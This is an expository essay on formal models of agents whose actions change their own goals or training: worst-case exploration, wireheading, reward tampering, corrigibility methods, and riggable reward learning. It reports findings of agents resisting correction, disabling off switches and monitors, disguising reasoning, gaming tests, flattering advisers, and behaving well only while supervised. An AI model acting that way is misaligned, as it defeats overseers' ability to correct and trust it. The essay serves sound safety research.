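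### What worst-case choice gives up

In the basic two-action example, the pessimistic agent never tries the new action on its own initiative, whatever β is. The "bad" model is more likely, with probability 0.7, so the agent always takes it into account. An ordinary Bayesian planner with the same posterior tries the new action immediately. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice.

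A more patient maximin agent may explore. With p between 0.05 and 0.6 and γ = 0.99, trying has a worst-case value of 0.520, above 0.5. But if the set includes p = 0, the agent won't explore however patient it is, because in the worst case the trial always wastes a round.

Infra-Bayesian learners avoid this by applying the worst case only within each hypothesis. Suppose a designer enters "the new action always pays 1" and "the new action always pays 0" as separate hypotheses. An agent with low regret against both must try the new action, since otherwise it would lose 0.5 per round if the first were true. If the designer combines them into a single hypothesis, the best guaranteed reward is 0.5, and an agent that never tries the new action has no regret. What the agent explores therefore depends on which uncertainties the designer expects it to resolve and so enters as separate hypotheses.

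The limits of a set matter just as much. At γ = 0.9, the maximin agent refuses a trial when the lowest value of p is 0.05 and accepts one when the lowest value is 0.10, because the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. Someone who can't settle on one probability may find it no easier to defend an exact lower limit. The pessimistic agent derives its set from a posterior and a single number β, which leaves less to choose, but the posterior still depends on a prior.

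Worst-case choice can also be inconsistent over time. Diffractor and Vanessa describe an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first of two possible environments, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

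Before the toss, always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so it guarantees 0.5. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 and 0.25, so it guarantees only 0.25. If the agent can't randomise, its best plan is to always say "tails". But once the coin lands heads, an agent that looks only at what can still happen finds that either answer could get it 0, so it no longer has a reason to prefer "tails". A bonus of 0.01 for saying "heads" would make it abandon its plan.

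They fix this by having the agent remember what its policy would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Weighted by the chance of tails, this is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With these amounts included, "tails" again guarantees 0.5 and "heads" guarantees 0.25, or 0.255 with the bonus. The agent keeps to its plan, but its choice has to depend partly on possibilities it knows didn't happen. Someone who thinks only the remaining possibilities should matter will find that hard to accept.

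### The case for one wide prior

A Bayesian with a single prior needs no such repair, because the best plan before an observation remains best afterwards. Good's theorem about free information also relies on a single prior. A Bayesian can still express considerable doubt about p without using a set of priors. If every value from 0.05 to 0.6 is equally likely, p averages 0.325, and trying the new action at γ = 0.9 has value 0.629. The maximin agent rejects the new action because of one extreme value that it has no particular reason to believe. On this view, Ellsberg's experiment describes how people choose but doesn't show that they should choose that way.

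The same Bayesian would respond to misspecification by widening the prior until it includes the true world, as Cohen and Hutter do. This works for an idealised agent, but a real agent has to approximate, and the models it can compute with will again leave out the true world.

A wide prior doesn't guarantee exploration. In Cohen and colleagues' earlier example, the agent considered every step at which an action might start giving reward, yet it stopped trying the action after one late failure. EXP3, which keeps only one weight per action, would have continued to sample it, and over a long enough run its average reward would have approached that of the best fixed action.

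## Actions that change the agent's own goals

The agents so far have scored results the same way before and after every action. Suppose instead that trying the new action changes how the agent scores results. After one trial, the agent scores the new action at 1 every round, whatever its actual reward, and so takes it forever.

At γ = 0.9, an agent that overlooks this change expects 0.615 from trying the new action, because it assumes it would return to the known action after a failure. But it never returns, so it gets 1 every round if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, for an expected value of 0.3. An agent that foresees the change and judges it by its present evaluator compares this 0.3 with the known action's 0.5 and refuses to try. An agent that judges by its later evaluator expects 1 and tries the new action.

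By the agent's present standards, the change of evaluator is equivalent to a trap. The known action still yields 0.5, but the agent no longer chooses it, so trying the new action is worth 0.3, the same as when every bad action led to a trap. A trial is worth making only if the new action is good with probability above 1/2, compared with 1/11 when the evaluator stays fixed, and greater patience doesn't lower this threshold. After the change, the agent can't detect a loss from its own scores, because it scores every round at 1.

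### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still has it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

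In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will have in the next round. The utility function is the evaluator here, and scores each history from 0 to 1. Ordinary learning happens within a single policy, so it doesn't count as a change.

Let h be the history so far and h′ the history after action a and its result. Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and u⁺ and π⁺ the ones it will have after the action. The three agents value an action as follows:

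- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u⁺(h′) + γ V(h′, π)]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ V(h′, π)]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ V(h′, π⁺)]

V is the value of continuing from h′ with the policy shown, calculated by the same rule. The ignorant and realistic agents keep the same u throughout the calculation, while the hedonistic agent scores each later round with the utility function it will have by then. Applied to the two-action example, and rescaled by (1 − γ) as before, the formulas give:

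| Agent | Value it expects from trying | Choice | Value it gets, by its original evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1 | Tries | 0.3 |
| Ignorant | 0.615 | Tries | 0.3 |
| Realistic | 0.3 | Refuses | 0.5 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible value by switching to a utility function that gives 1 to everything, so switching is an optimal policy for it. After the switch, it may act in any way. In the worst case, it acts only to survive and keep collecting perfect scores, and it could be hard for people to stop.

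An ignorant agent gives actions the same value if they have the same effect on the world and differ only in how they change the agent, so it may damage itself by accident. The risk is greater in the two-action example, because the action that changes the agent is also one it wants to try for the information.

The theorem about realistic agents formalizes Omohundro's argument. If the initial policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every policy the agent later adopts also acts optimally by the initial utility function. Suppose the agent could adopt a policy that would choose worse after one possible result. Because the agent assigns every result a positive probability, adopting that policy would lower its expected utility, so it would do better to keep its current policy. The same reasoning applies in every later round. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code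 to run faster.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference between hedonistic and realistic agents with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent types the command and then only has to keep anyone from reversing it. A realistic agent foresees that if it typed the command, it would stop caring about winning and win fewer games. That outcome has lower utility under its present utility function, so it goes on playing chess.

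Others had reached parts of this result earlier. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2011) and Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), discussed value functions equivalent to the realistic one. Hibbard proved that at least one optimal policy never modifies the agent. Everitt and colleagues point out that ignorant agents have such a policy too, so its existence doesn't rule out harmful changes. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

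### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes the agent can choose how it acts in the world separately from how it changes itself. In the two-action example it can't, because trying the new action also changes its evaluator. If the new action were good with probability 0.6, trying it would be worth 0.6, and a realistic agent would accept the change of evaluator, because it preserves its goals only as far as doing so serves those goals.

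The agent must also know which actions modify it, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. The assumption is demanding for an agent that learns only by acting. Suppose the agent assigns probability c to the new action changing its evaluator. Trying the action then has value 0.615 − 0.315c, so a realistic agent tries it if c is below about 0.37. Trying it could reveal whether the change is real, but by then the agent would no longer judge the change by its original evaluator. It would have to learn about the danger in some other way, such as by reading its own code or watching what happened to a similar agent.

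The third assumption is that the results the agent expects don't depend on how it has modified itself. This fails when others can inspect the agent. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent that always takes both boxes would gain 5 per round if it could commit to taking one box before the prediction. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mentions a similar exception to goal preservation. An agent may want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to make deals with it.

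### Resisting correction

A realistic agent protects its initial utility function even if the designers made a mistake in writing it. Everitt and colleagues list this as a caveat, and the two-action example shows why it is hard to avoid. Suppose the designers always wanted the agent to take the new action but put the wrong values in its evaluator. They offer an update that would make it prefer the new action forever. The agent compares 0.3 with 0.5 and refuses, as it did when the same change was an accident, because its calculation doesn't consider whether a change corrects its utility function or corrupts it.

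The same problem affects an agent that is still learning its goals. A realistic agent that learns by replacing one utility function with another would rather stop learning.

### Removing exploration

Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Exploration methods added to the agent, such as ε-greedy exploration or Thompson sampling, usually lower its expected utility according to its own beliefs.

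In the original two-action example, an agent that explores with ε = 0.1 might also be able to rewrite its own policy. If it gives the new action a 0.3 probability of being good, its present policy has value 0.532, while trying the new action immediately has value 0.615. It would therefore delete the random exploration and try the new action sooner. The trial was already part of the best plan because of the information it brings, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to remove it.

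The designer added random exploration to protect against a bad prior. With the careless prior of 0.05 from the earlier example, the agent values this exploration at about 0.484 and never trying at 0.5, so it deletes the exploration. If 0.3 was the right figure, the deletion lowers the agent's true value from 0.532 to 0.5.

Self-modification therefore threatens exploration that the agent's own beliefs don't support. That includes much of the exploration BayesExp and Inq do, so a realistic agent built from either one would have a reason to rewrite itself and give up its guarantee of asymptotic optimality. A designer could instead build the value of information into the evaluator. Knowledge-seeking agents, for example, get more utility from histories they considered improbable, so a realistic agent of this kind would want to keep exploring.

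Self-modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn without changing its goal. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that revise their own learning process, and warns that choosing revisions by their short-term results on limited data can lead to overfitting. This resembles the optimizer's curse, with candidate revisions in place of actions. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that changes that raise expected performance can leave an agent less able to learn from later corrections. For example, an agent that has decided never to try the new action might delete its "good" model to save memory. If it expects no further evidence, it will calculate that it loses nothing by doing so, but after the deletion even a reliable label could not change its mind.

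### Corrupting the evaluator's input

An agent can keep its evaluator intact and still get a perfect score by feeding it false information. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't rule this out. The chess-playing agent that leaves its utility function alone might still alter the chess program so that it reports a win.

In 2011, Ring and Orseau studied agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They argued that agents that seek reward, a set goal or correct predictions will all use the box. Hibbard restates the argument for reward-seeking agents. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it can earn without the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.5, using the box is better once P exceeds 2/3, and the agent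 can bring P arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring.

In the two-action example, suppose the new action installs a filter that makes every payment look like 1. An agent that scores the payments it sees expects a score of 1 from trying that action, even if it is realistic and its evaluator never changes. After the trial, it has no reason to prefer either action, because both payments now look like 1.

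Hibbard's remedy is to have the agent score its beliefs about the world, using a model it learns from its actions and observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He cares whether they are happy and judges this from his mental model of them, so he would avoid any delusion that made the model wrong. An agent that scored its beliefs about the true payments would gain nothing from the filter, provided it knew the filter was there. The designer must describe what matters in terms that will match something in the learned model, or the agent fails. Hibbard supports the remedy with two worked examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

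*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates input tampering with a small grid where an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four cells, and it can tape fake pictures of diamonds over its camera. Its best policy under the ordinary reward is to cover all four cells with fakes and walk to the goal area. Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs can solve this case because the camera starts clean and the agent can later clear it, so a model that predicts future observations well must keep track of the real diamonds.

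A reward that depends on the whole history of actions and observations can also work. In principle, it could be positive only while the agent follows a policy known to do the task. But a designer who knew such a policy could usually program it directly.

### Designs that remove the reason to tamper

The 2019 paper also compares designs for an agent that can change its reward function. In another version of the grid, the program that computes reward wrongly gives more reward for rocks than for diamonds. A user corrects the program if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two cells that switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1.

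| Design | How the agent scores possible futures | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | By the reward function in force at each moment | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, allowing for later changes | By its present reward function, knowing that a change would alter its later choices | Avoids the user and the special cells, and collects rocks |
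| Current reward function, ignoring later changes | By its present reward function, as if its later choices would still serve it | Neither avoids the user nor uses the special cells, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | By what the user intends, which it infers from the user's feedback | Visits the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | By the reward function it would have had under a fixed safe policy | Collects diamonds |

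The realistic agent, which allows for later changes, protects the mistaken preference for rocks. An agent that ignores them makes the same calculation as the ignorant agent. The 2016 paper treated that calculation as a fault because it leads to accidental damage, but in the grid it lets the user correct the agent. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. In the two-action example, the agent that ignores later changes fails to avoid the change of evaluator and averages 0.3.

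These results also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores the state of the world without giving weight to what the reward function will later be. If others can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to show that it will cooperate. An agent that allows for later changes might also alter its reward function just to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would reveal something useful.

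Even an agent that accepts correction can waste effort. It may push rocks into the goal area for several rounds, then have to push them out again once the user corrects it. Agents that use direct learning or a counterfactual reward function can plan for the correction.

The counterfactual design gives the best result in the two-action example. Suppose the safe policy is to take the known action forever. The evaluator would never have changed under that policy, so the agent keeps using its original evaluator even after trying the new action. It can then return to the known action if the new one fails, so trying is worth the full 0.615. This works only if the trial doesn't damage the part of the agent that calculates what would have happened. The design can also lead the agent to ignore a genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

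Direct learning depends on the designer's account of how feedback relates to the user's intentions. If that account is wrong, the agent may dismiss good feedback as uninformative. It may also value information so highly that it uses unacceptable means to get it, such as forcibly interrogating the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining designs, so that the agent learns what the user wants but ignores the effect of any later change to the learning process. The user could then replace that process if it caused trouble.

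### Learning algorithms under modified actions

Common learning algorithms also differ in whether they account for later changes to the agent, often without the designer intending it. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments released in 2017, includes one in which an agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal. The whisky gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later actions random, so the goal becomes harder to reach. In the tests, the Sarsa algorithm took this effect into account and the Q-learning algorithm did not.

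Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, trace the difference to how each algorithm estimates the value of the situation after an action. All three algorithms below add the reward just received to γ times the estimated value of a next action, but they choose that next action differently:

- Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value.
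- Virtual Sarsa uses the next action that the agent's policy selects.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the agent really carries out, after any interference.

Suppose an agent faces the changed two-action example many times, with a fresh new action each time, and treats being stuck with the new action as interference with its choices. Q-learning assigns a failed trial a value of 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5), as if the agent could return to the known action. Empirical Sarsa assigns it 0, because the agent never does return. Averaged over good and bad actions, the estimated value of trying is 0.615 under Q-learning and 0.3 under empirical Sarsa, the same as for the ignorant and realistic agents respectively. The convergence proofs require the agent to carry out every action in every situation infinitely often, so the Q-learner would need some experience of the known action after a trial.

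Langlois and Everitt show that the difference does not come from whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, which was the suspected cause at the time of the 2017 tests. Virtual Sarsa does learn about its own policy, yet it ignores interference just as Q-learning does.

They also tested evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward. Their main test lets the agent choose between doing a task in simulation and for real. Completing the task gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent goes to the real task, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes it abort, for a reward of −3. The environment reverses the agent's choice of task 10 per cent of the time.

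| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

The average rewards can be calculated from the payments. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. An agent that chose the real task and always completed it honestly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well only in the simulation, where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

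Langlois and Everitt tested learning algorithms in two of the 2017 environments, which they adapted to make learning easier. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa ignore interference, so they left an off switch alone but also drank the whisky, which impaired them. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

A designer can sometimes get the right behavior in both the whisky and off-switch cases by recording the two kinds of interference differently. If the whisky environment records the action the agent intended, the random stumbling that follows becomes part of how the world responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. The designer can still treat the off switch as interference, which Q-learning ignores. This approach fails when the interference depends on the agent's whole policy, as it does with the supervisor who checks the simulation. It also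 requires the designer to know about the whisky beforehand.

### Accepting only authorised changes

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to make an agent accept correction without accepting damage. The designer names certain channels for updates, and the transformation changes the agent's goal so that it has no reason to resist updates sent through them.

Suppose the designers send an update that takes effect at once and makes the agent take the new action forever. By its present evaluator, accepting is worth 0.3 and continuing with the known action is worth 0.5. If the agent can block the channel at a cost of 0.02, it will do so, for a value of 0.48. Hudson's method has three steps:

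- Let the agent refuse updates for free. Refusing is worth 0.5, so the agent no longer has a reason to pay for blocking the channel.
- Score every action by what it would be worth if the agent refused the update, whether or not it does refuse. Taking the known action now scores 0.5 either way.
- Add a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.01, taking the known action and accepting the update scores 0.51, while blocking the channel scores at most 0.49.

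The agent maximises this score one round at a time, and the predicted values account for long-term consequences. Hudson proves that the transformed goal loses no performance before an update arrives, and that no other goal that accepts updates does better. A change caused by the new action itself doesn't pass through an approved channel, so the agent still values trying the action at 0.3 and refuses. The approved channel lets the agent distinguish correction from corruption, which the realistic agent couldn't do.

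The proof assumes that two agents with different goals get the same results from the same action, an assumption that fails with Newcomb-like predictors. Blocking the channel must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because otherwise the agent has no firm reason not to block it.

In Hudson's first grid experiment, an agent heading to a target was supposed to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but accept an authorised one. Agents trained with the transformed goal usually did this, while agents trained by the other methods almost never did. Rewarding an agent for accepting shutdown can lead it to trigger shutdowns deliberately, and forbidding it to refuse shutdown can lead it to disable the signal first.

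Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time on average, but only 1 per cent of the time when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still tried to exploit the tests about 92 per cent of the time, so accepting shutdown didn't make them behave better in other ways. The experiment shows that these models can follow such a goal when it is described to them, but Hudson hasn't yet tested whether training would instil it in a language model.

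## Goals learned from the results of one's own actions

A designer who can't write down the right goal can have the agent learn it from what people say or how they react. But the agent chooses whom to ask and when, so its actions affect what it learns about its goal.

Suppose an agent thinks two goals are equally likely to be the right one. It gets 1 for pursuing the first goal if that goal is right, 0.4 for pursuing the second if that goal is right, and 0 for pursuing the wrong goal. Before it starts, it can ask one of two advisers. The impartial adviser names the right goal, and the biased adviser always names the first.

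If the agent scores itself by whichever goal it ends up with, it expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 from asking the impartial adviser and 1 from asking the biased one, so it asks the biased adviser even though that answer carries no information about which goal is right. An agent that treats the right goal as an unknown fact expects only 0.5 from asking the biased adviser, since it would then pursue the first goal and be right half the time. It asks the impartial adviser instead, because that adviser's information raises its expected score by 0.2.

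### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that separate these agents. In their account, a learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to every candidate reward function R, given a complete history h. The process is uninfluenceable if these probabilities come entirely from beliefs about the environment:

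P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over possible environments μ

The environment determines which goal is right, and the history only helps the agent work out which environment it is in. The agent can choose how soon to find out, but it can't change which goal is right.

The second condition, unriggability, is weaker. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history h′, this expectation is the same for all policies π:

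Σ P(h | h′, π) × e(h), summed over complete histories h

*Reward function learning*, an essay on the same problem, describes an unriggable process as one that is both independent of the policy and Bayesian. Bayesian here means that the agent's current estimate equals the average of the estimates it expects to have later.

If the agent can ask only the impartial adviser, the process meets both conditions. Whether or not it asks, the expected result is half the first goal and half the second. Adding the biased adviser makes the process riggable, because asking that adviser puts all the weight on the first goal.

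Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of the parent the child asks. If each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other parent, the chance of "banker" is 1/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career. No fact about the environment could make both answers right, so the process is influenceable.

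Their chess example is more worrying. A coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can have the goals swapped, so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. Each goal still has probability 1/2, so the process remains unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of environments is large enough. The new process may involve odd goals. In the career example, when both parents would say "banker", the goal becomes one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The chess problem therefore remains, because the theorem shows only that the same behaviour would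 be right for an agent with some other, stranger set of possible goals.

### Accepting a certain loss

Suppose the biased adviser charges 0.2, which counts as a loss under either goal. If the agent pays and then pursues the first goal, it scores 0.8 under the first goal and −0.2 under the second. If it pursues the first goal without asking, it scores 1 and 0. Paying is worse under both goals, and the agent knows beforehand what the adviser will say.

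The agent pays the biased adviser anyway because it values doing so at 0.8, compared with 0.7 for asking the impartial adviser and 0.5 for going straight to the first goal. The last value is only 0.5 because, without an answer, the agent would give each goal half the weight when scoring itself.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. They also prove that the goals of any riggable process can be relabeled, preserving weighted averages between them, so that the best policy does accept one. An agent with a riggable process might therefore never take such a loss with its actual goals, but a process with the same structure and some other goals would lead to one.

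The researchers tested the career example in a small grid. The banker's reward function gives 10 for collecting money, the doctor's gives 1 for collecting a stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each move. The father stands one square from the start and the mother two. Two agents learned by Q-learning, over 1,000 runs. The standard agent takes its goal from the first parent it meets, and if it meets neither, it weights the two reward functions equally. The other agent's goal is whatever the mother would have said if it had walked straight to her. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct.

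| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
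| Both the same, but the agent doesn't know which | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second, it avoids both parents because either would give it the less rewarding goal. Both behaviours are expected when an agent maximises a riggable score, so better planning wouldn't prevent them.

The other agent uses the counterfactual design from the previous section, so the designer must choose the imagined policy well. If that policy were "ask the biased adviser", the agent would always learn the first goal.

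Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic correction that adds back to the agent's goal whatever its action removed from the average. After asking the biased adviser, the agent's goal would still be half the first and half the second. It would expect 0.5 from that adviser and 0.7 from the impartial one. But the correction produces only an unriggable process, so it wouldn't stop the agent in the chess example from swapping its goals.

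### Whether human feedback can meet the conditions

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because what people say later depends partly on what the agent has already done. To prevent rigging, the designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

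A designer can train a reward function on feedback collected in advance and then freeze it. The agent can't influence the reward function after that, but it can't learn from later corrections either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at first, the chatbot may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them. Retraining may not help, because by then Charlie may say he wants to stay as he is.

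An agent using direct learning, from the previous section, still learns from the person's answers, but it treats each one as evidence about a fact it can't change, such as what the person wanted before the agent started. Suppose the impartial adviser names the first goal whenever the agent flatters them. An agent that takes the answer as final flatters the adviser because it expects a value of 1 from doing so. An agent that knows the effect of flattery avoids it, because it expects only 0.5 from a flattered answer and 0.7 from an honest one.

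The second agent's learning process is uninfluenceable only because the agent has an accurate model of the adviser. If it wrongly believes that flattery has no effect, it expects 0.7 whether or not it flatters the adviser. It then has no reason to seek or avoid flattery, and it will believe any answer that flattery produces. The formal conditions are relative to the agent's prior, so a process can satisfy them even when the feedback is worthless.

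Common ways of training language models from human feedback don't make this correction. People compare finished answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer, whatever their reasons. Carroll and colleagues point out that without special measures, this rewards a model for flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. We think human feedback could come close to meeting the conditions for narrow questions where the agent has little contact with the people answering. It seems much harder in a long conversation, where the agent learns from a person's opinions while also changing them.

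### When training makes the change

In the adviser example, the agent chooses an answer and the learning process changes its goal accordingly. Training can also change an agent when no one gives an answer. Policy-gradient methods sample an action from the agent's policy and use the resulting reward to adjust the policy, making well-rewarded actions more likely. The agent's choices therefore determine which of its tendencies training strengthens.

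Suppose a policy in the two-action example takes each action with probability 0.5, and its probability of taking the new one depends on a single adjustable number θ through the logistic function. The simplest policy-gradient update, with a step size of 1, adds to θ the reward times the slope of the log-probability of the chosen action. If the policy takes the new action and gets 1, its probability of taking it again rises to 0.62. If it gets 0, nothing changes. If it takes the known action and gets 0.5, the probability of the new action falls to 0.44, and after ten such rounds in a row it is about 0.17. The known action has become more likely merely because the agent took it. (Practical methods usually subtract a typical reward first, which reduces this effect.)

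An agent that understood this process could in principle use it to protect its present goals. Turner (2022) argues this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, as part of a wider claim that agents trained by such methods will not mainly value reward itself. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

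Turner's example is an agent whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and early in training these concern rubbish and bins. Later, the agent learns that it could press the button itself, but that doing so would strengthen its tendency to press buttons and it would then stop putting rubbish away. That would be a bad result by its current goal, so a realistic agent would leave the button alone. Turner thinks this is why people who know that a drug would be intensely rewarding often decide never to try it.

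Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy don't contradict this, because they assume the agent tries everything often enough. Turner replies that a capable agent won't explore like that, since trying every action once would quickly kill it. He has a point about policy-gradient training in particular, where actions come from the policy itself. If the agent almost never presses the button, training has almost no presses to reinforce. But if a designer adds random exploration that presses the button in 1 per cent of rounds, the chance of no presses in 1,000 rounds is about 1 in 23,000.

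### Objections to the argument

Critics of the essay reply that training selects for policies that get high reward, and that "do whatever brings reward" gets more of it than "complete the task" whenever the two lead to different actions. Suppose both policies get a reward of 1 on 95 per cent of training tasks, and only the first gets it on the rest. The first then averages 1 and the second 0.95, so longer training should favour the first.

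Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, and that evolution selected for reproduction without producing people who care mainly about reproducing. The first point holds only if the other thing accompanies reward without exception, which is a strong assumption about any real reward function. The second shows that selection need not produce an agent that wants the thing selected for, but it gives little evidence about how often selection will produce one.

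Timing is another difficulty, because the agent must understand what the button does before first pressing it. Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands it, which requires the designers to know when that happens. Language models complicate this because they already know a great deal about reward when reinforcement learning begins. The 2022 essay does not analyse this case.

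Turner restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. An agent that plans with an explicit estimate of future reward is by design closer to a reward optimiser, and he accepts that the idealised agent AIXI is one.

An agent that can keep a good goal through training can also keep a bad one, as the realistic agent can. Quintin Pope remarks in the essay's notes that the agent would probably want control of the button after all, to stop anyone from using it to change its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. The designers might find this as alarming as reward-seeking, although the agent wouldn't be seeking reward.

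Turner returned to the subject in December 2025, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. By then, language models were often passing tests by unintended means, such as writing the expected answers into a program. He distinguishes this from altering the reward signal for its own sake, and says there is little evidence that models do that. He also concedes that his old argument about timing is weaker for language models, because they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

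One reply to the 2025 essay accepts that the evidence is against pure reward optimisers, but argues that training may make sufficiently capable systems into partial "fitness-seekers", which would be unsafe for similar reasons. This reading seems reasonable. The 2022 argument refutes the view that reward must become an agent's goal by definition. But whether an agent would steer its own training to keep its goals depends on its foresight and its control over exploration, and the argument does not show that an agent would have either.

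### Choosing an experience that changes the chooser

Calculating the value of an action that changes the evaluator requires choosing which version of the evaluator to use. Philosophers discuss the same problem for people. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul considers experiences that teach a person something nobody can know without having them, and that also change what the person cares about. Her main real example is having a first child, and she also uses the invented example of becoming a vampire.

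Paul argues that a person can't decide whether to have a child in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and comparing how good it would be. Before having the child, they don't know what it would be like for them, so they can't assign it a value. Afterwards they may have different preferences, and comparing outcomes doesn't settle whether to use the old preferences or the new ones. She suggests deciding instead by whether they want to discover what they would become.

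One objection to the first half of the argument is that ignorance about a value is still only uncertainty. The agent in the two-action example has never tried the new action, yet it can assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 to the possible rewards. A prospective parent could likewise base probabilities on the reports of many parents. Paul replies that someone who decides this way gives up their own point of view on how they want to live and defers to statistics about strangers.

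The objection has a further problem when trying the new action changes agents' values. If everyone who tries it comes to score it at 1, they will all report a reward of 1, including the seven in ten who would have scored it at 0 by their original standards. People changed by an experience can therefore agree sincerely about its value even when their reports don't show what it is worth by the chooser's present standards.

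### Weighting past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that people should make decisions using a weighted average of their past, present and future values. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values making her own decisions more than conforming, which favours conservation work. But she expects that police work would make her value conformity more, and that she would then be glad of her choice.

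For the new action that changes its own evaluator, let w be the weight on the later self and 1 − w the weight on the present one. Trying it is worth:

(1 − w) × 0.3 + w × 1 = 0.3 + 0.7w

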